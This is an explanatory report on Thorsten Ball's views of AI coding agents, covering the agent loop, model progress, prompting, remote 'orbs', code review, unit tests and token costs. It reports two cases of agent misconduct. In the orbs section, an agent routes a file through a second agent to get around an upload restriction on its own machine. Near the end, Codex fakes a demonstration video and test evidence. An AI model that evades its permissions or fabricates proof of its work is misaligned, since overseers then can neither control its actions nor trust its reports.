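# Thorsten Ball on how AI agents will change software engineering work

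## How coding agents work and how fast Ball thinks they are improving

Thorsten Ball is a software engineer and writer who argues that AI systems will write nearly all code. His self-published guides, *Writing An Interpreter In Go* and *Writing A Compiler In Go*, teach programmers how programming languages work by having them build one. He worked at Sourcegraph, which makes tools for searching large codebases, and then at Zed, which makes a text editor for programmers. In early 2025 he returned to Sourcegraph to work on Amp, a coding agent. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools to read files, edit them and run commands until it has finished a task. Ball returned because he believes that being able to talk to an "alien intelligence" that edits code changes everything, according to *Agent, take the wheel*, a Changelog podcast interview. Sourcegraph later spun Amp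 off into its own company, which had 20 people by January 2026. Ball writes in *About me* that he is a co-founder of Amp, so he sells the kind of tool whose success he predicts.

In September 2026 Ball posted sixteen short predictions on X, where they spread widely. On 19 September he republished them on his blog as *What I believe about the future of software development* (2026). He writes that he did so to "plant my flag" and keep a permanent record of what he believed that month. The predictions include the deaths of code review and the terminal, and Ball notes that some only describe how companies like Amp already work. Most of the others assume that the models inside coding agents will keep improving fast. Ball has discussed the pace of that improvement since March 2025 in his newsletter, *Register Spill*, and on *Raising an Agent*, a podcast he records with Quinn Slack, who was Sourcegraph's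 chief executive when the podcast began.

### The loop inside an agent

Ball explained how a coding agent works in *How to Build an Agent* (April 2025), a tutorial that drew nearly a million views in its first week. It builds a working agent in under 400 lines of Go code, most of which Ball calls boilerplate.

The first 90 lines produce only a chat program, which keeps a list of messages. Each time the user types a message, the program adds it to the list and sends the whole list to Claude, Anthropic's language model. It then adds Claude's answer to the list and prints it. Anthropic's server keeps no memory between requests. If the user gives a name in the first message, Claude can use it five messages later only because the program resends that first message with every request.

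Tools turn the chat program into an agent. Ball defines an agent as a large language model with access to tools that let it modify something outside the context window, which is all the text a model can take into account at one time. He demonstrates tools without writing new code by instructing Claude to answer any question about the weather with "get_weather" and a place name. When he asks about Munich, Claude replies in that form. Ball then types in by hand that Munich is hot and humid, and Claude continues with that information. A real tool works the same way, except that a program recognises the phrase and carries out the request. Model providers offer a standard format for describing tools, but everything that passes between program and model is still text.

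The finished agent has three tools, which let the model read a file, list the files in a folder and edit a file. Suppose a user asks it to rename a function. The program adds the request to the conversation and sends the conversation to the model with descriptions of the three tools. The model has not seen the file, so it replies with a call to the reading tool that includes the file's name. The program reads the file from disk, adds the contents to the conversation and, without waiting for the user, sends everything back. The model then replies with a call to the editing tool that includes the text to replace and its replacement. The program makes the change on disk, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything again. When a reply contains no tool call, the program prints it and waits for the user's next message.

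The same loop handles failure. In Amp's *Raising an Agent, Episode 1* (2025), Ball described a failed edit in the Amp prototype. The model called the editing tool with an argument in the wrong format, and the program returned an error message. The model changed the argument and failed again. It then created a new file with the full contents it wanted and ran a terminal command to move that file over the old one, a workaround nobody had programmed. Such workarounds do not always succeed. In another case from the same episode, an edit failed while the model was fixing a series of function calls one by one. The model then wrote a script to fix them all, but the script did not work either.

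Ball wrote the tutorial first for people who were using Amp and kept asking him how it recovered from such errors. He recalled in Amp's *Raising an Agent, Episode 5* (2025) telling them that Amp did nothing special. It sent the error message to the model, and the model tried something else. He concluded that an agent is just "an LLM, a loop, and enough tokens", with no secret ingredient. Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token. The difference between the 400 lines and a product like Amp is what he called elbow grease.

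If that is right, an agent gets better mainly when its model does. In May 2025, Ball compared his own product, Amp, to wooden scaffolding around the model that should fall away as the model improves. The model also limits what the agent can do. Claude 3.7, which Amp used at the time, kept leaving a comment wherever it had deleted code, and no instruction reliably stopped it.

The tutorial proves that the loop is simple, but not that the model accounts for everything, and Ball and Slack do not quite believe that themselves. Slack said in the same episode that in 90% of the failures he saw when users shared their sessions, the agent was not building the program it was changing, so it had no way to notice its mistakes. Often a few lines of instructions fixed that. This makes it harder to judge progress from daily use, because someone who works with agents for a year learns to prepare the codebase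 for them, and part of what feels like a better model is that preparation. Ball has described this happening when he was building a terminal program that drew characters wrongly. He kept pasting screenshots into the conversation until he had the agent add a command that let it take its own. After that it could find rendering faults without him.

### From spring 2025 to autumn 2026

In March 2025 Ball thought that programmers had used less than 5% of what Claude 3.7 could do. He said that even if models stopped improving that day, there would still be enough to build for the next few years. In April, though, he agreed with the web developer Josh Comeau that AI was better at enhancing developers than replacing them. He compared it to a mechanical arm for a player who still has to know how to hit the ball but can now hit it further. He preferred the idea of a programmer with eight such arms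 to that of an agent that fixes tickets by itself. In May he wanted a power drill for the grunt work of programming, and he warned that models were still poor at editing large files.

Two model releases in November 2025 changed Ball's tone. Google released Gemini 3, which he called the best model he had used as an agent so far (*Joy & Curiosity #63*), and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 about a week later. By the first days of January, he was writing in *Joy & Curiosity #68* that Amp "is now faster and better at writing code than I am" and that typing code by hand felt like taking out a sewing needle after the sewing machine had broken down.

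He gave his fullest account of the shift on 22 January, in Amp's *Raising an Agent, Episode 9* (2026). Most people named Opus 4.5 as the turning point, but Ball credited Gemini 3. When Slack asked where he had been too pessimistic about models, Ball named two things. He had thought that models could not write good prose, until Gemini 3 produced a convincing imitation of his writing. He had also assumed that a programmer would always direct an agent in short exchanges, checking each result before giving the next instruction. The new models could take on a whole task and test their results as they worked, which led him to the slogan that the factory had replaced the assistant.

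Other programmers put the change at about the same time. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on language models, wrote on 4 January that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had crossed an invisible line beyond which many harder coding problems opened up. In February he quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Karpathy's view carries some extra weight because, according to Ball, he had dismissed agents' output as slop only the previous autumn. These are impressions, and they did not hold for everyone. Fogus, a programmer who maintains the language Clojure, reported no success at all with language models in that work and said that writing code was not the bottleneck there. Ball quoted this with approval, with the one caveat that it was no guide to what other programmers would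 find.

Ball thinks many programmers remained unimpressed mainly because their trust in models lags behind the best available ones. He estimates the lag at two to six months, so someone who says an agent cannot do a job has often tried an older model. In *Joy & Curiosity #72*, written around the start of February, he added other possible reasons, including lazy prompts, too little money spent, and the false belief that a small model on one's own computer shows where the large ones are heading. He called the change of mind a one-way door. Some of this is easy to check by asking sceptics which model they used. Taken together, though, these reasons can explain away nearly any bad experience, which leaves few failures that would count against the agents themselves.

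Ball said in January that toolmakers' work on getting weaker, cheaper models to perform well would be outdated in half a year, because newer models had already solved the same problems. That is the closest he comes to stating a rate of improvement. His own view of the frontier has moved at least that fast, from Gemini 3 in November to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 in February, when he pointed readers to them in *Joy & Curiosity #73*. In the same issue he revisited questions he had asked a year earlier, such as whether programmers would write documentation for models to read, and found that most of them now sounded naive. He also highlighted an experiment by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, who had set a team of agents to build a C compiler and mostly left them to it. Carlini had not expected this to be anywhere near possible so early in 2026.

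By April, Ball's knowledge of how to handle models was also becoming outdated. Nobody needed to begin a prompt, the written request to a model, by telling the model that it was a senior engineer. Ball wrote in *Joy & Curiosity #82* that programmers would soon no longer have to watch how full the context window was, and he was convinced that the models would keep improving.

A much larger test came in July. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, had used Anthropic's model Fable to rewrite Bun in the programming language Rust. At Anthropic's public prices, the rewrite cost about $165,000. The model wrote 690 million tokens. Because of the loop, it also read 72 billion cached tokens (text that the provider had already processed in an earlier request), or roughly a hundred for every token it wrote.

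Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, during which all other work on Bun would have stopped. At $150 an hour, a rate Ball has cited for skilled programmers, three people working 2,000 hours each would cost $900,000, more than five times the cost of the port. But Sumner also wrote that the project would never have gone ahead that way, and that the realistic alternative was to skip the rewrite and keep fixing bugs. Ball agreed, and asked whether a company that had to pay the public prices would do it now. The port shows what the model could do, but not who would pay for it, since the rewrite is cheap compared with three salaries but expensive compared with not doing it. In January, in *Joy & Curiosity #69*, Ball had also been surprised to learn how many programmers thought a $200 monthly subscription was the real cost of the tokens they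 were using.

Ball made his most enthusiastic statements in autumn 2026. He opens issue #99 of his newsletter, *Register Spill*, by claiming that "something changed" with two new models, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that benchmark scores do not capture it. In issue #100, he compares the latest arrival, which he calls Jev, to a confetti bomb that made everything before it look grey. In the September post, he reports that models had written him 900 lines of C for an Arduino, a small hobbyist circuit board. The code compiled without errors and ran perfectly on the device, and he expects 900 lines to seem trivial in the future.

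A claim that benchmarks miss the change is hard to check with benchmarks, but their scores do differ between the two models that Ball groups together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, combines many tests into a single index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra came first on this index with 166, and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering tests alone, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164. Willison's impression is closer to Ball's. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026) describes three jumps in the abilities of models and coding agents in the year since Opus 4.5, so on this account the change of last winter was one of several.

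Armin Ronacher, another well-known programmer, had a very different experience with Astra. In *Astra for Coding* (2026), Ronacher calls the model incredibly impressive but says he does not currently know how to use it for real software engineering. He had let it run for 35 hours on a version of Python with two new features, leaving it free to organise the work and start further agents. It used about 4 billion tokens and delivered "absolutely nothing of value". Ball's usual explanations do not fit this case well. Ronacher used a frontier model, spent heavily and was experienced with AI; Ball had recommended one of his essays on AI sceptics that April. The task may account for part of the difference. The rewrite of Bun could be compared with the existing program, whereas Ronacher's Python had to be designed along the way. He had also deliberately given up control over how the model worked.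 His experiment shows that a model can keep running for much longer without producing anything its user wants, though a single weekend's test cannot show that Astra is bad at programming.

More broadly, Ronacher questions what progress is for. He compares AI engineering to a kind of farming that produces more per square metre but no more per farmer. If he is right, models could improve as fast as Ball says and programmers might still gain little from it.

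### Months for models, a generation for software

Ball distinguishes how fast the models are improving from how fast the world's software will change. In the last item of his September post, he writes that all this will take a while to play out, and he expects "new software" to need a generation to replace the old. He thinks some people will still have jobs writing code in ten years, just as some developers today work happily with ASP, a Microsoft web technology from the 1990s, but he asks his readers whether they would want such a job.

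The post does not explain why the second process should be so much slower, but the podcast gives some reasons. To get the most out of agents, a company has to rebuild its codebase around them, and Slack warned in January 2026 that this means a lot of work up front, with no immediate return and probably many arguments within the team. Cost is another obstacle. Slack had said in May 2025 that most companies could not suddenly absorb a 10% or 20% rise in the cost of their whole engineering staff. Ball's remark about a frozen Claude 3.7 had also implied that people would need years to make use of an existing model.

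Ball sometimes expects faster change. In February 2026 he wrote that a lot of software would die quietly in the next few years. The two statements can both be true if small programs go before large ones, such as a bank's accounting system. He was responding to the technology writer Federico Viticci, who had used an agent to make a TV remote control app and wondered why anyone would still look for one in a store. In the same issue Ball quoted Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who thinks that a complete change of companies and their products will take longer than a career or a generation.

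Ball gives spans of time for his predictions, such as half a year, a few years or a generation, but no probabilities, and he does not say by what date a model will be able to do a particular job. His ten-year estimate would come true whether a thousand or ten million people still wrote code for a living in 2036. He says only that "in the future" people will no longer find bugs in a model's code within a reasonable time.

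## From writing code to directing agents

Better models have changed what Ball writes, but he still writes a lot. To prepare a talk for Laracon US, a conference for web developers who use the Laravel framework, he reviewed the last 2,000 prompts he had sent to agents. In the talk, *Think Harder* (2026), given on 29 July, he called his method boring. He uses no frameworks and only one or two skills, which are saved instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for them. He wanted the audience to remember to ask themselves, before sending any prompt, how the model is supposed to know what they mean.

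### Where the information comes from

A model can interpret a request only with information from its training or its context window. Its training data covers roughly the public internet, including years of programmers' questions and answers. The context window holds the agent maker's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far, the results of every tool call and the prompt. Code from the codebase helps only after the agent brings it into the context window by reading a file or running a search. Programmers cannot change the training data, so Ball's advice concerns the context window.

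Ball's example of a bad prompt is "fix the bug with the upload". The model can't tell which bug or which upload is meant unless a file in the codebase explains it. A colleague would ask, but Ball says the model will cheerfully agree and then fix whatever it takes the bug to be. He asked the audience to imagine that someone snatches a brilliant senior engineer off the street, drives them away with a hood over their head, sits them down at a computer with an unfamiliar codebase and hands them a note with those six words on it. More skill would not help the engineer much, because the note doesn't identify the bug.

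His prompt for "daemon mode", a feature that lets Amp run on several machines while its user controls it from elsewhere, is at the other extreme. The first two paragraphs point the model to three folders and three files and explain roughly how the parts connect. Ball then describes what the new command should do when it starts and adds constraints that the model could not have guessed. The command should work inside an existing repository without making extra copies of the code, manage the processes it starts, and kill them all when it shuts down. Some of the prompt is vague. He wanted the new part to be "super super thin", and he asked the model to keep one idea in the back of its head. He included these things because they were only in his own head.

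He says the prompt worked. To change the feature two weeks later, he named the relevant files and attached a screenshot of a long chat in which he and two colleagues had discussed how it should behave. Amp released the result in July, in *Agents, Anywhere*.

Ball calls another of his habits the "one-two punch". He first asks the agent to find something out, then makes his request once the answer is in the context window. When queued messages worked in Amp's terminal program but not on its website, he first asked the agent to study the terminal version, which he called the gold standard, and then asked it to fix the website. If he had only written that queuing was broken, the model would have had no working example to follow.

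Ball's favourite prompts are short. For one of them, he attached a screenshot of a colleague's complaint that a menu on Amp's website didn't show clearly enough that it scrolled. He asked for descriptions in the menu and a scrolling hint, and told the agent to send back a screenshot from the storybook, a site that displays interface components in their different states. The agent worked for 15 minutes on a remote machine and returned two screenshots of the fixed menu.

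The agent used AGENTS.md files to find out how to start the site and take a screenshot of it, since the prompt didn't explain either. These are text files in a codebase that contain instructions for agents working there. Most coding agents load an AGENTS.md file automatically when they read another file in the same folder. The one at the top of Amp's codebase contains the command for starting the development server and the rules for writing storybook pages. Another, in the storybook's folder, contains the storybook's address and instructions for checking the result.

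The short prompt depends on a lot of earlier writing. In *Putting an Agent in an Orb*, Ball (2026) counted 41 AGENTS.md files in Amp's codebase. He also described a 428-line script that prepares each new machine, a second script that gets the server into a working state, and a web address that logs the agent in as any test user. He summarized this work as "don't make them guess". Two weeks later, in Amp's *The Local Dev Env is Dead* (2026), he credited the models, saying that the team had no secret sauce and no skill that taught agents to confirm their changes. The earlier essay is the better guide for anyone who wants to copy him, because the same short prompt could easily fail in an unprepared codebase.

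### Ball's theory of why agents fail

Ball had been thinking about this question since late March. In *Joy & Curiosity #80*, an issue of *Register Spill*, he tried to explain why agents sometimes produce great results and sometimes do not. He argued that a task goes well when everything needed to solve it is in the prompt, the codebase or the training data, and badly when there is a gap the programmer has not noticed.

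An agent has a good chance of fixing a button that does not change when the pointer hovers over it, because the prompt states the problem, the code shows what the button is, and the training data covers hovering. It is much less likely to succeed if the programmer cannot describe the bug or the desired result. It can also go wrong if the programmer assumes that a feature will follow one design, but the codebase allows fifteen others and nothing in the training data counts against them.

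Ball admits that "theory" is too big a word for this. It is a good checklist, but it is hard to disprove, because after nearly any failure someone can name a fact the model lacked. The cases that test it are those where the model had the information and failed anyway. Ball has reported some himself, such as Claude 3.7's habit of leaving unwanted comments. In *Amp is now available. Here is how I use it*, Ball (2025) also warned that Claude began to forget instructions from the first prompt once a conversation passed about 100,000 tokens.

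In issue #80 Ball also recommended an essay by the computer scientist John Regehr, who offers a different remedy. Regehr thinks nobody can trust a model to do a job well when it is free to do it badly, so programmers should use automatic checks to remove that freedom. These checks would help even if the model had all the facts.

Sometimes the programmer does not have the missing knowledge either. In July, Ball was working on a video with someone who knew nothing about editing, and he thought an agent might soon do it for her. Then he realised she would not know what to ask for. She had seen jump cuts in films but did not know what they were.

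### From the sidebar to orbs

In May 2025 Ball kept Amp open in a sidebar of his text editor and guessed that it wrote 70–80% of the code he committed. He called this paint-by-numbers programming because he put in the lines and numbers and the agent put in the colours. He made the architectural decisions, supervised critical code closely and kept his conversations with the agent short. He bet that programmers would need to learn how to prompt well for at least another six to twelve months, and fourteen months later he was teaching prompting at Laracon.

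By January 2026 Ball had declared the assistant dead and the factory its successor. In Amp's *Episode 9* (2026), he described the factory as a programmer sending tasks from anywhere to many agents, which work in a codebase that lets them test their own results. For example, he said, teams file tickets for bugs because the programmer who could fix them is busy until next week, but an agent can start investigating in the time it takes to write the ticket. Quinn Slack thought the two jobs left for people would be giving agents tasks they were likely to finish and improving the codebase so that agents could finish more.

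Two weeks later, in Amp's *Episode 10* (2026), the two announced that Amp would withdraw its editor extension. Agents now ran for 45 minutes at a time, so there was little point in watching them from a sidebar. The team had also begun to put agents' convenience before its own. A colleague had rewritten one of its code-checking tools in a way that made the editor worse for some people. The team briefly undid the change, but Ball said the team was willing to make such trades.

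Amp published *The Coding Agent Is Dead* (2026) on 19 February, according to the company's *News* (2026). It has no byline, so it counts as a company statement, although Ball probably wrote at least part of it. In July he recalled, a little uncertainly, adding its line about a bullet that had already left the chamber. The title overstates the argument, which concerns only the current generation of agents. Amp held that the newest models needed so little help from the program around them that nearly any agent would get good results. It said the bottlenecks were now how a company organised its codebase and how its people used agents. Amp also said its extensions would stop working on 5 March.

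Days later, Ball wondered whether they should have said "solved" instead of "dead". Amp still sells a coding agent, and Slack said in July that demand was growing strongly just as the team had come to see its existing product as obsolete.

Amp launched orbs, its replacement for the sidebar, on 30 June. An orb is a remote, isolated machine in which an agent works, and each new conversation gets its own. In *Agents in Orbs*, Amp gave a launch price of $1.66 an hour per orb and suggested sending a group of agents after eight different bugs at once. If each bug took half an hour, the machines would cost less than $7, plus tokens.

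In *Joy & Curiosity #90*, Ball compared orbs to async functions, parts of a program that run in the background while the rest carries on. He had expected them to feel like remote copies of his own computer. He now often ends a prompt by telling the agent to run all the tests, fix any bugs and push the result, then switches to another agent. Once, he noticed a label appearing when it should not have and sent an agent a screenshot with a sentence about it. After a call with a customer, he found the bug fixed.

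On 17 July Amp began letting agents start other agents and exchange messages and files with them. A sample prompt in Amp's *From Agent to Agent* has four agents test the same feature at four screen sizes. Ball described a case from the same week in which an agent in an orb lacked permission to upload a file to the company's storage. It asked him to start Amp on his own machine, which had permission, then opened a conversation there, sent the file across and asked the second agent to upload it. Ball was thrilled, and he had agreed to the workaround, but the agent had still found a way around a restriction on its own machine. That is a reason to think carefully about what each connected machine is allowed to do.

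By August, Ball was starting far more agents than before and asking them for complete proof that their work ran (Ball, 2026, *What I Want to Tell You About Orbs*). His colleagues had changed their habits too. Ball reported in *Joy & Curiosity #94* that after the whole team had to wipe its laptops, at least five people forgot to restore their personal settings because they worked only in orbs. Ball still used his own machine for tasks that needed sensitive credentials, such as access to the live database. Amp conceded that people would probably always create some code locally, under close supervision.

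In September Ball extended this to everyone's tools. He predicts that people will stop using terminals, text editors and command-line programs, and that remembering their commands will seem arcane. He also expects models to become fast enough to generate interfaces on the fly, and argues that many menus and settings screens exist only because software cannot understand what users want. The prediction about terminals fits his own habits, as he never liked Google Cloud's command-line program and now has agents run it for him. Interfaces show less sign of disappearing at Amp, which released apps for iPhone, Mac and Android between August and October 2026 and added a menu for choosing models in November.

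### How much of Amp's code AI writes

Ball told the Laracon audience that AI had written 99% of Amp. The figure is based on an informal poll he held in July among his colleagues, a team of about twenty. He asked them to choose from a few ranges for how much of their code AI wrote. One colleague picked the lowest range, below 90%, and said he still wrote about 10% by hand. When Ball pressed him on what kind of code that was, the colleague began to raise his estimate of AI's share. Nobody counted lines of code, and everyone who answered works for a company that sells a coding agent.

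It is still believable that they type very little. Two of them said they had not opened an editor in months, and Nolan's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (2026) had reported in February that engineers at major technology companies were saying they had stopped writing code. Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026) gives a figure from Cursor, a competitor of Amp, that is easier to check: agents with their own machines were behind more than 30% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) that Cursor merged internally.

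The 99% figure also leaves out much of the work. In the daemon mode prompt, Ball decided what the feature would do and where it would fit before the model wrote any code, yet all the resulting code counts as written by AI.

### Whether agents make programmers faster

A team can hand over nearly all its typing and still produce no more than before. The best-known test of this is by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. The developers expected AI to speed them up, but tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The result is now historical, since it describes the tools from when Ball was still working in a sidebar.

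METR (2026) published an update in February, based on a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI now cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first study and by 4% for the new recruits, but both confidence intervals include no change.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

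Ball's current way of working would be even harder to measure. Someone who starts an agent and then turns to another job cannot easily say how long the first job took, and some of METR's participants reported this problem. Ball says Amp ships more than ever, but he gives no before-and-after figures. He may well be right about a small team that has rebuilt its codebase for agents, but a company with an older codebase could not infer from that what to expect. METR's first trial also showed that programmers can misjudge their own speed.

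### What tokens will cost

More agents running for longer use more tokens, and Ball expects that some people won't be able to get enough. In September he predicted that for the next few years these people will be "playing second league", much as only some people could afford a personal computer in the 1980s and 1990s. He also doubts that programmers will use cheaper models, because a smarter one makes fewer mistakes and needs fewer turns. Slack had argued in January that a smart model often costs less over the whole job.

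The price of any given level of AI ability is falling fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, tracked the cheapest way to reach set scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). If the average rate of decline applied to coding, a job like the $165,000 rewrite of Bun would cost about $1,000 in two years. That is a big assumption, because none of the five benchmarks measures an agent working for days in a large codebase.

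Ball could still be right about people being priced out, because the newest abilities can stay expensive while last year's become almost free. As TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes, Epoch measured the cost of a fixed level of performance, not the average price of using AI. Programmers who always want the best model keep moving to a new one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that while the price of a given performance level fell, the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose because newer models use more computation.

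For now, it has become cheaper to start working the way Ball does. In January, Slack dismissed the kind of subscription customers wanted as too good to be true, but in July Amp introduced one for $20 a month. Subscribers can combine it with a ChatGPT plan that supplies the tokens. These low prices depend on OpenAI continuing to offer such plans.

The evidence is worse for Ball's doubt about cheaper models. In July, two months before he published his prediction, Amp itself used one for its "low" setting with *The Dial*. The model was GLM-5.2, which has downloadable weights and comes from the Chinese company Z.ai. Amp said such models had become seriously good and that users now only had to weigh capability against cost.

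The low setting is for tasks the user can describe exactly, and users can get second opinions from a stronger model. Amp shares Ball's worry that a weak model can make people pay three times for one result, but it also warns against using Fable to fix a typo. Amp's *Model Selector*, the menu it added in November, offers GLM-5.3-Flash alongside Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

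## Reviewing and testing code that agents write

Ball has given answers that seem to conflict about how much of the code people should read when agents write 99% of a product. In September 2025 he and Quinn Slack were guests on Latent Space's *Amp*, and the podcast's hosts wrote that the team shipped 15 times a day with no code reviews. In July 2026 Ball told the Laracon audience that the team watched some of its code very closely. In September he wrote that code review was "already dead".

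### What Ball expects people to stop reading

In a traditional code review, a colleague reads the changed lines in a programmer's pull request before anyone merges them. A team can drop this step and still have each programmer check what their own agents produce, so the first two statements are compatible.

After the July talk, the host asked Ball how he kept a mental map of an application he had not written by hand. Ball said that programmers need to know which code is load-bearing, meaning code the rest of the system depends on. At Amp this includes the protocol between the system's components, what happens when a component goes to sleep or wakes up, and the business logic. Agents wrote this code too, but the team watched it "like a hawk" whenever an agent changed it. People reviewed the code and wrote the business constraints in documents, and agents checked their changes against those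 documents. The team also recorded why the important parts worked as they did, so the next agent would not change them again.

The team reviews less towards the edges of the codebase. Ball said he did not care much about the CSS, the code that controls how a web page looks. He thinks programmers learn where they can relax by giving an agent a lot of freedom, seeing how far it gets and undoing the result if they have to.

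In September, Ball predicted that people will still review "the system and its composition", but not in pull requests or by looking through every line. He also predicted that they will be unable to find a bug in a model's code within a reasonable time. If that is right, reading load-bearing code line by line will be pointless too, and people will only be able to review the constraints and how the parts fit together. "Already dead" is a fair description of pull request reviews at Amp, but Amp's treatment of load-bearing code shows that the larger change he predicts has not happened even there. Ball does not explain how someone reviews a system without reading its code. The documents he described in July are the nearest thing to an example.

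Most other companies are much further behind. *The end of manual code review?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a survey of 500 engineering leaders in which 57% still required a person to review every line of AI-generated code. Some 29% said they spent more time on review than before AI coding tools arrived. Kirill Skrygan, chief executive of the programming-tools company JetBrains, told Stokel-Walker that in two years hardly any engineering organisation would still review code manually. He expects agents running on different models to check each other's work while people set the architectural rules. Skrygan has the same commercial interest as Ball, but anyone can check his forecast in November 2028.

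### What people get from code review

Ball had doubts about code review long before he worked on agents. In *Professional Programming*, Ball (2022) recalled blaming himself whenever he missed a bug in review, until he learned that his colleagues missed bugs too. He concluded that teams also needed other ways to verify code, and that a quick approval was sometimes enough for a low-risk change.

There is little evidence that he was wrong. In June 2026 about 60 industry leaders met in Switzerland at a retreat run by the consultancy Thoughtworks. According to its report, *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), nobody in the room could cite data on how many defects manual review catches. A 2013 study gives a partial answer. Microsoft researchers classified 570 review comments and found that only 14%, or about 80, concerned defects. In the others, programmers taught each other, shared context,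 suggested better approaches and maintained the team's norms.

In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) uses the Microsoft study in a direct reply to Ball. Osmani, who helps build a coding tool, agrees that people will stop reading a lot of code line by line. But he defines review as someone deciding what ships and being answerable for it, and he does not expect that to end. Ball's prediction does not address who is answerable. At a company of about twenty people, it is obviously whoever started the agent, but that is less clear at a large one. Osmani mentions an engineer who, two weeks into a job at a big company, described spending the days pressing enter on code that nobody read.

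Osmani also reports figures on code review from Anthropic, which sells AI review. An automated reviewer examines nearly every pull request at the company, and a person still approves each one. The share of pull requests that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Engineers mark less than 1% of the automated reviewer's findings as wrong, but that figure does not count the bugs it misses. When Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, it found that automated review would have caught about a third of them before release and missed the rest. Osmani believes that most of these bugs had got past careful people, which supports Ball's low opinion of human readers.

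Rachel Laycock, Thoughtworks' chief technology officer, goes further than Osmani. In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, which predates Ball's post, Laycock (2026) responds to Brian Houck of the research company DX. Houck had noted that the median pull request in DX's data had grown by 64%, and he feared that teams that automated review would lose the teaching and shared understanding that come with it. Laycock asks why teams wait until the code is finished to teach each other and build that understanding. She would have colleagues work in pairs and design together before anyone, human or agent, writes the code.

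Laycock would keep human review for exceptions, such as a fundamental change to the architecture, a sensitive security boundary, or a change the team does not feel confident about. This is close to how Ball treats load-bearing code, and she too wants engineers to understand systems rather than lists of changed lines. But Amp writes much of that knowledge down for agents, while Laycock wants people to acquire it by working together. If a team only wrote the knowledge down, its agents could be well instructed, but nobody on the team could tell when the instructions were wrong.

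### Whether programs will still need unit tests

Ball thinks unit tests, which check one small piece of a program in isolation, might die too. He compares them to training wheels and asks why anyone would keep those if they never fell over. His evidence is the faultless 900-line Arduino program. He wrote in *Joy & Curiosity #94* that in August he had also had agents program an ESP32, another small circuit board, with software that included a display of his active orbs.

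Programs like these are poor evidence about how useful unit tests are. They are new and small, and their owner can see straight away whether they work. Unit tests are most useful later, when someone changes one part of a program and unknowingly breaks another.

"Never" is also a demanding standard. Three weeks before Ball's post, Gorman (2026) wrote in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* that going from 90% to 99% reliability means making a tenth as many errors. Gorman thinks this step is as hard as reaching 90% was, and that going from 99% to 99.9% is equally hard. A team that ships 15 changes a day would ship more than one faulty change a day at 90% reliability, and about one a week at 99%.

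In issue #97 of *Register Spill*, Ball asked readers how many bugs they were willing to tolerate in their codebase. He wrote that the honest answer was not zero, and that a four-digit number would be too many. One bug a week might be acceptable. This position is more careful than the one about training wheels, because it makes testing a question of how much effort is worthwhile. Osmani similarly expects a team to stop reading its code sooner when it can easily check unread work and undo any failure the checks miss. Both take almost no effort for a hobby project on a circuit board.

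Ball still uses tests, and he often ends a prompt by telling the agent to run all of them. In 2022 he advised programmers to stop arguing about unit tests versus other kinds and to write whatever tests showed them that the system worked. The prediction makes more sense in light of this advice, if it means that checks on the whole system will replace checks on its smallest parts.

The best case for doing without unit tests comes from Centaur, a company that designed computer chips. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, Luu describes working there with no unit tests, almost no handwritten tests and no code review by default. Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

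Centaur achieved this by testing constantly. When Luu left in 2013, about 1,000 machines were generating and running tests for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers, or 25 machines per person. About 80% of the machines ran newly generated tests. The rest reran old tests, which took three months to complete, so engineers ran a ten-minute selection before committing a change. Luu is comfortable shipping code that no person has reviewed because this testing worked so well. Centaur supports Ball's conclusion but not his reason for it. Its engineers could do without unit tests because other tests kept catching their mistakes.

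Participants at the Thoughtworks retreat took a similar view, saying repeatedly that agents now produce code much faster than anyone can tell whether to trust it, which makes verification the bottleneck. For unfamiliar or AI-generated code, Thoughtworks recommends first measuring how much of it the tests exercise, then having an AI try to break the code without making any test fail. If the AI succeeds, the team should move on to mutation testing, inserting faults deliberately to see whether the tests catch them.

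Someone also has to check the evidence agents give for their own work. Luu once asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, it named a plausible change and said that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video and received a convincing one, in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. Luu then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the agent had faked the demonstration by building an artificial browser environment to produce the failure. The model was from 2025, but Ball also asks his agents for proof, often screenshots, which are easier to fake than videos.

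### Whether agents need good code

Ball argues that there is no proof that "good code" will matter in the future. He writes that people mostly call code good when it is easy, cheap or efficient for humans to work with, and that humans will not modify most code. He says it would be silly to think that an agent cares whether lines are at most 80 characters wide, and he invites readers to think the same way about every other property of good code.

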